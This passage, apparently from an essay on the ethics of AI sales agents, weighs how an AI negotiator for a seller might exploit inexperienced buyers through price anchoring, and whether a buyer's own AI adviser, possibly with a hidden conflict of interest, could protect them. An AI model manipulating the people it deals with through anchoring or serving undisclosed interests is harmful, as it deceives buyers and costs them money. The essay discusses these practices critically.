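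It isn't always obvious which party is inexperienced. Borden mentions a twelve-year-old who paid a trading-card shop $12 for an item he knew was worth $1,200, after the sales clerk made a mistake. Buyers might also pretend to be beginners to get a lower price. The agent can limit that problem by offering information instead of a discount. It loses little by telling the student that the price is negotiable and where to find a price guide, even if she turns out to be an expert.

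The four standards can be combined. Restraint towards beginners is the easiest to defend, because most people who approve of hard bargaining already accept it. Requiring a justifiable figure is a greater burden on the seller, who should know about it before he hires the agent.

### An AI adviser for the buyer

If the seller's agent has an unfair advantage, the buyer could use an agent of her own. It could find the car's usual price, suggest a counteroffer and remind her to consider what the seller will do if she leaves. Calo cites the legal scholar Scott Peppet, who expected technology to help consumers by letting them compare prices and terms while they shop.

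An adviser could also withhold the anchor from the buyer, which is more direct than warning her about it. It could estimate the car's value from sales records before reading the seller's message, then tell her only that the seller is asking more than the car is worth. His figure can't shift her judgment if she never sees it. Estimating first also helps protect the adviser, which may be open to anchoring itself.

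This would answer much of the complaint about lost reciprocity if the two agents are about equally good. In Anthropic's Project Deal, people with weaker agents got worse prices and didn't notice. A buyer with a free adviser might be in the same position against a seller with an expensive one, and might be less careful because she feels protected.

She also has to know whose interests the adviser serves. Calo describes the "buyer agents" who help Americans find a house. They usually receive a share of the commission, so they earn more when the buyer pays more, and some jurisdictions therefore require them to deal fairly with the buyer. A car-listing site's free adviser could have the same conflict of interest if dealers pay for the site.

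Protecting oneself from manipulation also takes time and money. Calo counts the effort consumers spend avoiding manipulation as one of its harms, even when they succeed. Klenk warns that governments will find it easier to educate the public than to restrain manipulators. If advisers became common, a seller might say that any buyer without one had only herself to blame.

That reply has some merit when the protection is good, like the sound safety device in Strudler's factory example. A buyer who pays $7,800 has much less to complain about if she turned down a free, competent and loyal adviser and knew why she might need one. The reply applies less to a buyer who has never heard of anchoring, because she doesn't know what she is turning down.
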